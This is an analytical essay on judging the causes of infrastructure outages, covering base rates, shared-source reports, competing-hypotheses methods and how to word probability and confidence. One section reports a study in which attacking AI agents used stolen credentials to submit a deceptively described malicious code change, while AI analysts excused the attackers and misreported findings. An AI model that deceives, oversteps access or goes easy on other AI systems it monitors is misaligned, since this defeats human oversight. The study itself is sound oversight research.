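### Two reports from one source

Suppose the interior ministry and the central bank each send the verifier a report blaming the AI system, and both rely on the government's logs. If the verifier treated the reports as separate evidence, it would apply the figures for the logs twice. Without any new evidence, the probability that an AI system acted alone would rise from 32% to 47%, and that of an ordinary fault would fall from 12% to 1%.

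Once the verifier has read the logs, a report that only repeats them is equally probable under all four explanations, so it should not change the verifier's probabilities. A report could still change them if it added facts that aren't in the logs, such as an engineer's account of the servers. The verifier should therefore trace each report to the observation behind it and count observations rather than reports.

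*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people working on a problem about a cyberattack struggled to combine related pieces of evidence, even when they had precise figures for how the pieces were related.

### What "no evidence of an attack" is worth

Officials often say early in an outage that they have found no evidence of an attack. The value of that statement depends on how likely their search was to find an attack if there had been one. Suppose there was a 10% chance of an attack before the search, so that 100 of 1,000 such outages are attacks. If the search never raises a false alarm, the results are:

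| Share of attacks the search would miss | Attacks it misses | All searches that find nothing | Chance of an attack after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (nobody looked) | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 70% | 70 | 970 | 7% |
| 10% | 10 | 910 | 1% |

An official could truthfully say "we have found no evidence of an attack" in all three cases. A verifier that finds no evidence should therefore report what it examined and roughly what share of attacks its search would have missed. That share is likely to be higher on the first day, because investigators have seen fewer records.

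Investigators may be able to measure how much they miss. Wijk and colleagues used AI to search for falsified records and found them in 96 transcripts. They believed the true number was higher, because they knew of several cases the search had overlooked, including one involving the agent that founded the main message board. A verifier with no known cases could plant artificial traces of an attack in a copy of the data and count how many its search finds. This test would probably overestimate how much the search catches, since a real attacker may hide traces better than a colleague planting them would.

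Investigators usually learn more from establishing a cause than from a search that finds nothing. Korb and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. The wet grass makes both more likely, but if it turns out that it rained, the chance that the sprinkler was on drops back to its usual level. In the same way, proof that a faulty update stopped the payments would make an attack about as unlikely as on any other day. An attack would still be possible, because somebody could have tampered with the update.

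### The American outages of November 2026

In the middle of November, seven well-known American organisations had technical failures within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) collected their explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Its explanation |
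|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A "technology issue" unrelated to security |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
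| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue, with no sign of a security problem |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Degraded service during routine maintenance |

The cluster of failures that led many people to suspect an attack is less striking when compared with base rates. According to Walker, the monitoring service Downdetector received nearly six million problem reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. Because the weekly figure is a count of complaints, one failure that affects millions of people can produce a record.

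Walker wrote on 17 November that no evidence so far pointed to AI-assisted hacking. The next day Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate and arose from maintenance and technical changes. He began, "Based on what we know today, after a great deal of diligence", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was more absolute, saying the outages had "nothing to do with a hostile actor". The administration also said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or involved malicious activity.

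These statements were probably right about most of the outages. Several organisations had identified a specific mechanism, so officials weren't relying only on a search that had found nothing. But the strength of the evidence varied. The FAA named the work that had gone wrong and the state where it happened, while United cited only a "technology issue". Clayton also spoke only a day after the failures at Apple, Marriott and the NSA, and "a great deal of diligence" doesn't indicate how many attacks the search would have missed. Some analysts told ABC News that the official account was plausible, but Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told it that nobody had fully explained anything.

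Official accounts of the NSA outage differed. The agency said service had degraded during "scheduled routine maintenance". Clayton told Fox News that organisations had been installing security patches after an October alert about PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Some systems did "not come back up", Clayton said, and "that is what has happened at the NSA today".

Both accounts could be true, since the agency might have installed the patches during planned maintenance. But on Clayton's account, AI contributed indirectly to the outage, because AI tools had helped to find the flaws in PHP. The agency's statement doesn't suggest this. Neither account mentions an attacker. A verifier asked whether AI caused the NSA outage would need to find out which patches the agency's staff were installing, and say whether they count an indirect role as a cause.

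Then reports of actual intrusions appeared. On 20 November, NBC News reported an attack on the Agriculture Department's system for paying farmers, and CNN reported that the FBI was investigating a breach of its criminal information database. According to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), the New York Times reported on 24 November that the CIA and Clayton's own office had recently discovered a breach of a system for analysing publicly available material. Backus and Miller noted in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (2026) that it was unclear who was responsible or how they had got in.

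The CIA breach shows why a verifier should limit a "no evidence" statement to the systems it has searched. Someone who took officials' assurances about the outages to mean that nobody was attacking the government's computers would have been mistaken. The assurances themselves may still have been correct, because the breach affected a different system and an intruder can copy data without interrupting any service. These reports don't say when the breach was discovered, so we can't tell from them whether Clayton knew about it when testifying.

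Coverage of the breach is also an example of reports that may share a source. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quoted an unnamed source saying that no other systems were at risk. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, relied on two unnamed people, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues relied on one. Some of these sources may be the same person. Xinhua, and Backus and Miller, largely repeated what other outlets had found. The five articles are therefore weaker evidence that the breach is over than five independent reports would be.

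### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

One of the best-known methods intelligence agencies use to weigh explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation. The analyst then counts only the inconsistent ratings and judges the explanation with the fewest to be the most likely. The method is meant to stop people from looking only for support for a favourite theory.

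ACH would lose useful information in the invented case. The logs are inconsistent with an ordinary fault, and the operator's records are inconsistent with an AI system acting alone. Neither source is clearly inconsistent with an attack directed by people or with staging, so ACH would rank those two explanations equally. Bayes' rule gives the attack a probability of 43% and staging 26%, mainly because staging started out much less probable.

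Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to receive half a day of training and use ACH, while the others worked as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and how common each trait was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, the right answer was the most probable tribe, at 46%.

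| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Ranked at least two tribes as equally likely | 80% | 19% |

The ACH group paid more attention to which facts were useful, but its answers were not noticeably more accurate. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use the method after brief training than of how it would work if they followed it exactly. The sample was small, and the analysts had an average of about 14 months' experience.

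Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH without exact figures, because a defender of the method could object that real investigators rarely have them. They gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguely worded evidence from sources of varying reliability, and ACH again gave no advantage. The participants were not professional analysts, and the experiment measured whether their probabilities were consistent, not whether they were accurate. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

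A verifier can reasonably use an ACH table as a checklist to make sure it has compared every piece of evidence with every explanation, but it should not treat the table's totals as likelihoods.

### Pooling independent estimates

Using Bayes' rule doesn't always improve estimates either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with a method that led people through Bayes' rule in stages. Neither method made people's estimates more accurate or helped them handle related evidence. In the same research, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious.

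Adjusting and combining the estimates afterwards worked much better. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%, and then averaged them across people. Both steps made the estimates considerably more accurate.

Korb and colleagues' system, BARD, lets a team map how causes and evidence affect one another, then does the Bayesian arithmetic. Team members exchange views anonymously and revise their answers, which reduces the influence of senior or forceful colleagues. The researchers compared 25 teams of six to nine people using BARD with 58 individuals using ordinary office software. On three problems, the average BARD team outscored the average individual by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, a very large difference.

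The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the software and how much from working in a team. The researchers also helped write the problems, supplied exact probabilities, and spread the work over five weeks, conditions that a verifier with 36 hours wouldn't have.

It could still ask several analysts to write down their probabilities before they discuss the case, check that each set adds up to 100%, and average them. Averaging helps most when the analysts make different mistakes. If they all wrongly assume that the government's logs are genuine, the average will contain the same error. It would help if at least one of them worked from the operator's records without seeing the logs.

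Setting out the Bayesian calculation is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the estimates, because it shows readers where they disagree. A legislator who thinks this government would never stage an outage can replace the 5% with a lower figure and recalculate.

### Using AI to examine the evidence

A verifier with a day and a half to review a large volume of logs will probably need AI to read them. Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

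The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent description attached. The AI analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were coordinating the attack. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

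One investigation with one model is too little evidence for Albergotti's conclusion from the episode that people cannot rely on AI to keep other AI systems in check. The researchers thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they themselves could not have done the work in six days without AI. They found no case of an AI analyst lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

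In the invented case, the verifier should ask the same questions about an AI analyst's report of "no sign of an AI attacker" as about an official's. The verifier needs to know what share of attacks the analyst would miss, which would be higher if the analyst tended to excuse suspicious behaviour. A second opinion from the same model adds little, since it may be lenient in the same way. The verifier would learn more by using a model from a different developer and having people read the original records behind the findings that most affect the likelihoods.

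## Putting likelihood into words or numbers

In the invented emergency, the evidence available by hour 36 gives a 43% chance that people directed an attack on the payment network. The verifier could print that figure or use a word such as "unlikely", as American and British intelligence analysts usually do. Each country has an official scale linking words to percentages, but the two scales differ.

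### The American and British scales

The American scale is part of ICD 203. The British one is the Probability Yardstick.

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | Yardstick term | Yardstick range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
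| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

ICD 203 has two sets of terms, which the table separates with a slash. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set. Analysts who mix them must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023.

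Adjacent American ranges share a boundary, so an analyst with an estimate of exactly 20% can choose between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps of about five percentage points between them. One gap includes 50%, so the Yardstick has no term for an even chance. Another lies between 35% and 40%, so a British analyst with an estimate of 38% would have to round it down to "unlikely" or up to "realistic possibility".

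The gaps in the Yardstick are deliberate and are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy, according to Defence Intelligence (2023), the part of the British military that developed the first version in the early 2000s. The UK Government gives a similar reason for using words rather than numbers. Most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and readers might think a figure such as 55% is more precise than it is.

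The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses overlapping probability terms. It defines "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%, so a 95% chance is both. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers may wrongly assume "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. A verifier can avoid this confusion by using ranges that don't overlap.

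### The same estimate on both scales

The verifier's findings in the invented case would read as follows:

| Finding | Probability | ICD 203 | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 19% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Attack directed by people | 43% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| AI acting alone | 12% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Staged by the claimant | 26% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
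| People caused it deliberately (attack or staging) | 69% | Likely | Likely or probable |

Under ICD 203, the leading explanation is "unlikely". This is accurate, since the explanation is more likely to be false than true. But staging, at 26%, is also "unlikely", and all four explanations are either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", even though the calculation assumes that one of them is true. A legislator might think the verifier had largely dismissed all four. The British term at least distinguishes an attack from staging.

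Word choice can also influence what readers think they should do. "Unlikely" draws attention to the chance that people did not attack the network, while "realistic possibility" draws attention to the chance that they did. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the opposite. A verifier that wants to leave the vote to the legislators therefore has a good reason to give numbers.

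An international verifier has to choose one scale and print it in its report. Otherwise its American and British members could agree on a likelihood of 43% but describe it in words that seem to conflict. They could also settle on "unlikely" when the Americans meant 44% and the British meant 25%.

### How governments came to define the words

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who served on the board that oversaw such estimates, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, but the official had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

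Kent and a colleague drew up a table of five terms, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Their first attempt had 11 terms, but they decided the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent sided with the "mathematicians" but admitted that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. He also saw the difficulty that arises with 43%, writing that even a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more negative than intended.

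Kent had questioned only his fellow board members. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same issue of the CIA's journal, reported a proper survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a term as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people gave a figure within 10 points of the most common answer. The analysts' answers included:

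| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The analysts largely agreed on what "probably" meant, but their answers for "serious possibility" clustered around two different values. Most understood "unlikely" to mean between 10% and 30%. Policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts did, so they may have read the reports as weaker warnings than the analysts intended. Wark thought that many people who disliked numerical definitions had probably not replied, so the survey may overstate the level of agreement.

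The best-known misunderstanding of this kind concerns the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that a plan to land an army of Cuban exiles in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, the officer who wrote the phrase said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy took it as much more encouraging. The invasion failed within days. The officer gave those odds afterwards, so hindsight may have affected them, and nobody can know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "25%" instead. But the phrase clearly did not convey the officer's view to him.

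### The 1976 trial of percentages

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, began printing percentages beside judgements in some of its reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the idea to two of the agency's directors, who thought analysts could be as precise as weather forecasters. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had also complained about phrases such as "hostilities possibly will".

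The agency asked 750 readers for their opinion, but only 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages and said the figures gave them more confidence in the agency's judgements, though readers who liked the change may have been more likely to reply. In July the agency extended the percentages to every major judgement in one series of reports. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form.

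Marchio found no definitive explanation of why it ended, but an important factor was that the officials who had pushed for it left. Demand was also weak. In a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 people who wrote or read intelligence, users seemed satisfied with traditional terms such as "probably", even though the terms did not mean the same thing to everyone. One analyst from the period blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgements proved right. Others feared that readers would think a hunch was more precise than it was.

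The trial measured whether readers liked percentages, but not whether they understood the reports better or made better decisions, so it is weak evidence for or against using them. The agency later told analysts, in a January 2015 memorandum, that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" (quoted in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*). ODNI had issued the revised ICD 203, which included percentage ranges, three days before the memorandum.

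### How readers interpret the official terms

An official scale for likelihood terms helps only if readers use it. David Budescu and colleagues tested ways of presenting the IPCC's scale, using sentences from its reports. Some people could click on a link to the definitions, while others saw the percentages in brackets beside each term. According to Wintle and colleagues, people with the link opened it only about one time in eight. The ranges people gave for the terms overlapped with the official ranges by an average of 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the brackets. Printing the percentages in the sentence also helped when Budescu and colleagues later tested people in 24 countries.

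Agreement was poor even with brackets. The IPCC's overlapping definitions may partly explain this, but people's interpretations of the terms were also related to their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. In the invented case, supporters and opponents of the government might likewise interpret the same word as different probabilities.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from American intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities the author could have meant, along with their best estimate. The researchers divided the overlap between a person's range and the official one by the full span of the two. For example, if someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%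 and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The term alone | 32% | 59% |
| The term, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| The term, with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| The term, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link or a pop-up ever used it. Readers would probably be no more likely to consult a glossary at the back of the verifier's report, especially when a newspaper quotes one sentence without it.

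The large improvement is not surprising, because the experiment partly tested whether people notice a number in front of them. It also measured understanding, and better understanding may not lead to better decisions. But readers first need to know what a verifier means, and doubling the overlap is worth an extra quarter of a line of text.

Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". Their average best estimate was 29% when they saw it in a sentence and 22% when they saw it alone. Their answers also varied more for the negative terms than for "likely" and "very likely". If the verifier described 43% as "unlikely", many legislators would probably imagine a figure 14 to 21 points too low. Professional experience doesn't solve the problem, since Wintle and colleagues also cite research in which intelligence analysts' own interpretations of the terms did not match their organisations' scales.

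The order of the word and the number also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people were more likely to think of outcomes at the extreme end of what was possible, or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

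Reports may even be able to drop the words and give only a numerical range. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, which re-examines Wintle and colleagues' data, cites a later experiment that used NATO's probability scale with 1,202 people. They understood the intended probability significantly better when they saw a range, with or without a word, than when they saw only a word.

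### Do numbers make estimates look too precise?

The British objection to numbers is that readers will take them too seriously. If so, legislators who see "43%" would be more willing to act on the estimate, and less interested in waiting for better evidence, than those who see the likelihood expressed in words.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested these predictions on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on members of the public. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Some read, for instance, that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain location, and others that there was a 65% chance they were there. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. In a sample of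 1,458 members of the public, those who saw numbers were also less willing to act.

The result for officials was less consistent. The other group, of 208, read about three kinds of operation, and on average its support was about the same with words as with numbers. The officials who saw "65%" may also have been more cautious simply because they took it as a lower probability than "likely", which Wintle and colleagues' readers thought meant about 74%. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the fear that numbers make people rush to act.

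Vague terms can also discard real information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them to fit common verbal categories made them less accurate. Those forecasters could practise on many questions, so the finding is less certain to hold for a single estimate that a verifier makes in 36 hours.

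The verifier's 43% is certainly not exact. It depends on a starting probability of 25% for an attack directed by people, and a reasonable person could have chosen 20% or 30%. If the probability of an ordinary fault makes up the difference, the results are:

| Starting probability of an attack directed by people | Result | ICD 203 | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | Unlikely | In a gap |
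| 25% | 43% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 30% | 48% | Roughly even chance | Realistic possibility |

Words do not remove this uncertainty, and they can make a small change look large. An increase from 43% to 48% would change the American description from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", and journalists might report that the verifier had changed its mind. A much larger increase, from 21% to 43%, would still be described as "unlikely". Writing "about 43%" and giving the range of reasonable results is a better way to avoid false precision.

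### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

People might still make less accurate estimates when they have to give them as numbers. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the group of 208 officials to judge the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true or would come true. Those who answered in percentages were more willing to go close to 0% or 100% than those who answered in words, and their answers were 14% less accurate, measured by squared error. The gap fell to 6% or 8% when the researchers used two other methods to translate the words into numbers. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the difference was not statistically significant.

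More recent evidence suggests that the choice between words and numbers matters little. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, apparently including some from the earlier study. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. They were similarly overconfident when they used words.

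A short warning made officials' estimates more accurate. Some officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain. Their average squared error was 0.274, about 6% lower than the 0.291 for officials who had not read the warning. The gain is modest, but a verifier could easily spare two minutes before its analysts write down their estimates.

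These were quick survey answers, and a team that has spent a day and a half examining logs may do better. The Canadian intelligence analyst Alan Barnes had his unit print figures such as "very unlikely (1/10)" in its reports from 2004 to 2011. Wintle et al. report that his colleagues resisted at first because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them and paid more attention to their own judgements. Friedman notes that Barnes and David Mandel examined 1,514 forecasts from Canada's intelligence service and found that the analysts had been too cautious, which suggests that regularly using numbers need not make professionals overconfident.

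### What the verifier should print

The case for printing numbers is stronger than the case against. Readers disagree widely about what words such as "likely" mean, and they rarely look up the definitions. The experiments give little reason to think that numbers make readers reckless, and the risk to analysts seems small and possible to reduce.

A verifier should therefore state each likelihood as a percentage, followed by the term and its official range. The range alone is not enough because "Unlikely (20–45%)" could mean 22% or 43%, and legislators might treat those very differently. The term is worth keeping because journalists and politicians will want one and will choose their own if the verifier doesn't supply it.

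For the invented case, the Yardstick is the better choice, mainly because calling the leading explanation "unlikely" would give the wrong impression. The Yardstick's gaps matter little when the sentence already includes the percentage. An estimate of 38% can be written as "38%, between unlikely and a realistic possibility". "Realistic possibility" is not ideal, since it resembles the "serious possibility" that confused Kent's colleagues, which is another reason never to print it without a percentage. The verifier's main finding on the cause could read: "There is about a 43% chance that people directed an attack on the network (a realistic possibility, meaning about 40% to just under 50%)."

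## Stating confidence separately from likelihood

In the invented case, the verifier puts the chance that the government staged the outage at 26%, and the chance that an AI system acted alone at 12%. One of these figures depends much more than the other on a guess, but readers can't tell that from the percentages alone. A confidence rating is meant to show them the difference.

### Changing one starting figure

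The verifier's starting probability of 5% for staging was largely a guess. Somebody with a lower opinion of this government might have chosen 10%. Suppose the extra five points come from the ordinary fault, which drops from 60% to 55%, and every other figure stays the same. Out of 1,000 imaginary outages:

| Explanation | New starting probability | Outages that match both pieces of evidence | New result | Earlier result |
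|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 55% | 25 | 14% | 19% |
| Attack directed by people | 25% | 60 | 35% | 43% |
| AI acting alone | 10% | 16 | 9% | 12% |
| Staged by the claimant | 10% | 72 | 42% | 26% |

Moving five percentage points from an ordinary fault to staging in the starting estimate raises the final probability of staging by 16 points, and staging replaces an attack as the leading explanation. The effect is so large because the logs and the operator's records both fit staging well. About 72% of staged outages would produce that evidence, compared with 4.5% of ordinary faults, so each point counts 16 times as much under staging as it did under an ordinary fault.

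The estimate for an AI system acting alone barely moves, because the same 16 outages match the evidence and are now a slightly smaller share of a larger total. At least against this change, it is firmer than the estimate for staging, which is fragile.

This is a sensitivity test, in which the verifier changes one assumption, keeps the others fixed and sees how far the result moves. An estimate may change little in one test and a lot in another. The 12% estimate relies on the assumption that the operator's records would miss an AI attacker's traffic only 20% of the time. If the accused system could have used routes outside the operator's network, so that the records would miss its traffic 60% of the time, the chance that it acted alone rises to 28%. The verifier should therefore test the assumptions it is least sure of.

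Legislators often have reason to care whether an estimate is likely to change, because they can ask for one more record before voting or grant powers that lapse in a week. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that in classical decision theory a fragile 26% and a firm 26% call for the same choice, but that holds for someone who must choose once and on the spot. There is also an ethical reason to state confidence separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that jurors should not convict a defendant merely because guilt seems very likely, since a guilty verdict requires concrete evidence. Many people would also want concrete evidence before ministers start to rule by decree.

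### The American and British rules

ICD 203 allows analysts to base their confidence in a judgement on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. It forbids them to put a confidence label, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood.

If a verifier writes "We have low confidence that the government probably did not stage the outage," some readers will think the verifier suspects staging. To prevent this, the rule requires likelihood and confidence to be in separate sentences: "The government probably did not stage the outage. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the government could have altered the logs."

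British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. According to the UK Government, they use an evaluation tool with three categories, which would apply to the staging estimate like this:

| Category | What it covers | The staging estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Information base | The information and sources behind the assessment | Two sets of records, one of them from the government under suspicion |
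| Analytical rigour | How analysts examined the information | Separate estimates by several analysts and a sensitivity test, all within 36 hours |
| Complexity and volatility | How the subject affects the assessment, including how fast events are moving | New records could arrive within hours |

The published guidance doesn't explain how the three categories combine into one rating. A "low" rating seems right here, since careful analysis can't make up for logs that the suspect controlled. British analysts also write a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence. A legislator would learn more from that statement than from the rating.

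### Objections to confidence ratings

Some of the harshest criticism of confidence levels comes from inside American intelligence. A 2019 paper for the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, argued that they should be refined or replaced. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. Agencies settled on the labels high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. They all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Most reports appeared to default to "moderate".

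Failing to separate confidence from likelihood can have serious consequences. In October 2002, American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask whether this meant that the analysts thought the claim 90% likely, or that they thought it about 60% likely and mostly agreed with one another.

A verifier can handle inconsistent definitions by printing its own. A harder objection is that confidence and likelihood rest on the same factors. The verifier's doubts about the government's logs already affect the 26%, because the calculation assumes that a government staging an outage could easily have written such logs. If the verifier then adds "low confidence" because of the logs, a reader may discount the figure again for the same weakness. ODNI's 2019 paper called the two ideas "separate but not separable", and said it would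 be nonsensical to forecast with low confidence that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow.

In everyday speech, "low confidence" can also mean doubt. Someone with low confidence in a bridge thinks it may fall down. In 2023 the US Department of Energy judged that a laboratory accident was the most likely origin of COVID-19, and attached low confidence to that judgement. VICE's *What Low Confidence in the Lab Leak Theory Actually Means* explained the distinction well, but its opening sentence reported that the department had "low confidence" in the theory. Anyone who stopped there would have thought the department doubted the explanation it had ranked first.

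If legislators make the same mistake, they may pass over the verifier's finding in favor of a claimant who admits no doubt. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that experts can do harm by stating what they know so hesitantly that overstated claims displace it.

### Dividing confidence into three parts

Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" is too vague because it combines several things that can vary independently. They propose reporting each one:

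- *Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which an estimate rests on evidence about this case and not on what the analyst assumed beforehand. The staging estimate does badly, as the sensitivity test showed.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how far apart sensible people could be. If they might start staging anywhere from 2% to 10%, with the ordinary fault making up the difference, they would end between 12% and 42%.
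- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the estimate is likely to change with further work, given the time and resources available.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows why it helps to state confidence separately from likelihood. In spring 2011, officials' estimates of the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. The evidence was still circumstantial and officials still disagreed, as they had the previous autumn, when Obama asked for more intelligence. But by spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and delay gave the occupants more time to leave. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, the only part of the uncertainty that had changed much was responsiveness, meaning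 how much new intelligence might shift the estimates, and this determined the timing of the raid.

They tested the idea on 223 national security officials at the US National War College. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability that the intelligence was right, along with a short phrase for each part of confidence. All three parts affected the officials' answers. On a seven-point scale, their average support for gathering more information was:

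| | Analysts disagreed | Analysts mostly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate could change substantially | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| The estimate was unlikely to change | 5.01 | 4.31 |

The officials were keen to wait when waiting might teach them something, whether or not the analysts agreed. When waiting probably wouldn't teach them anything, they were more willing to act, though much less so if the analysts disagreed. They used the information sensibly without being told how.

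In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each of the three parts of their confidence on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed a pattern from question to question, so they were not just noise.

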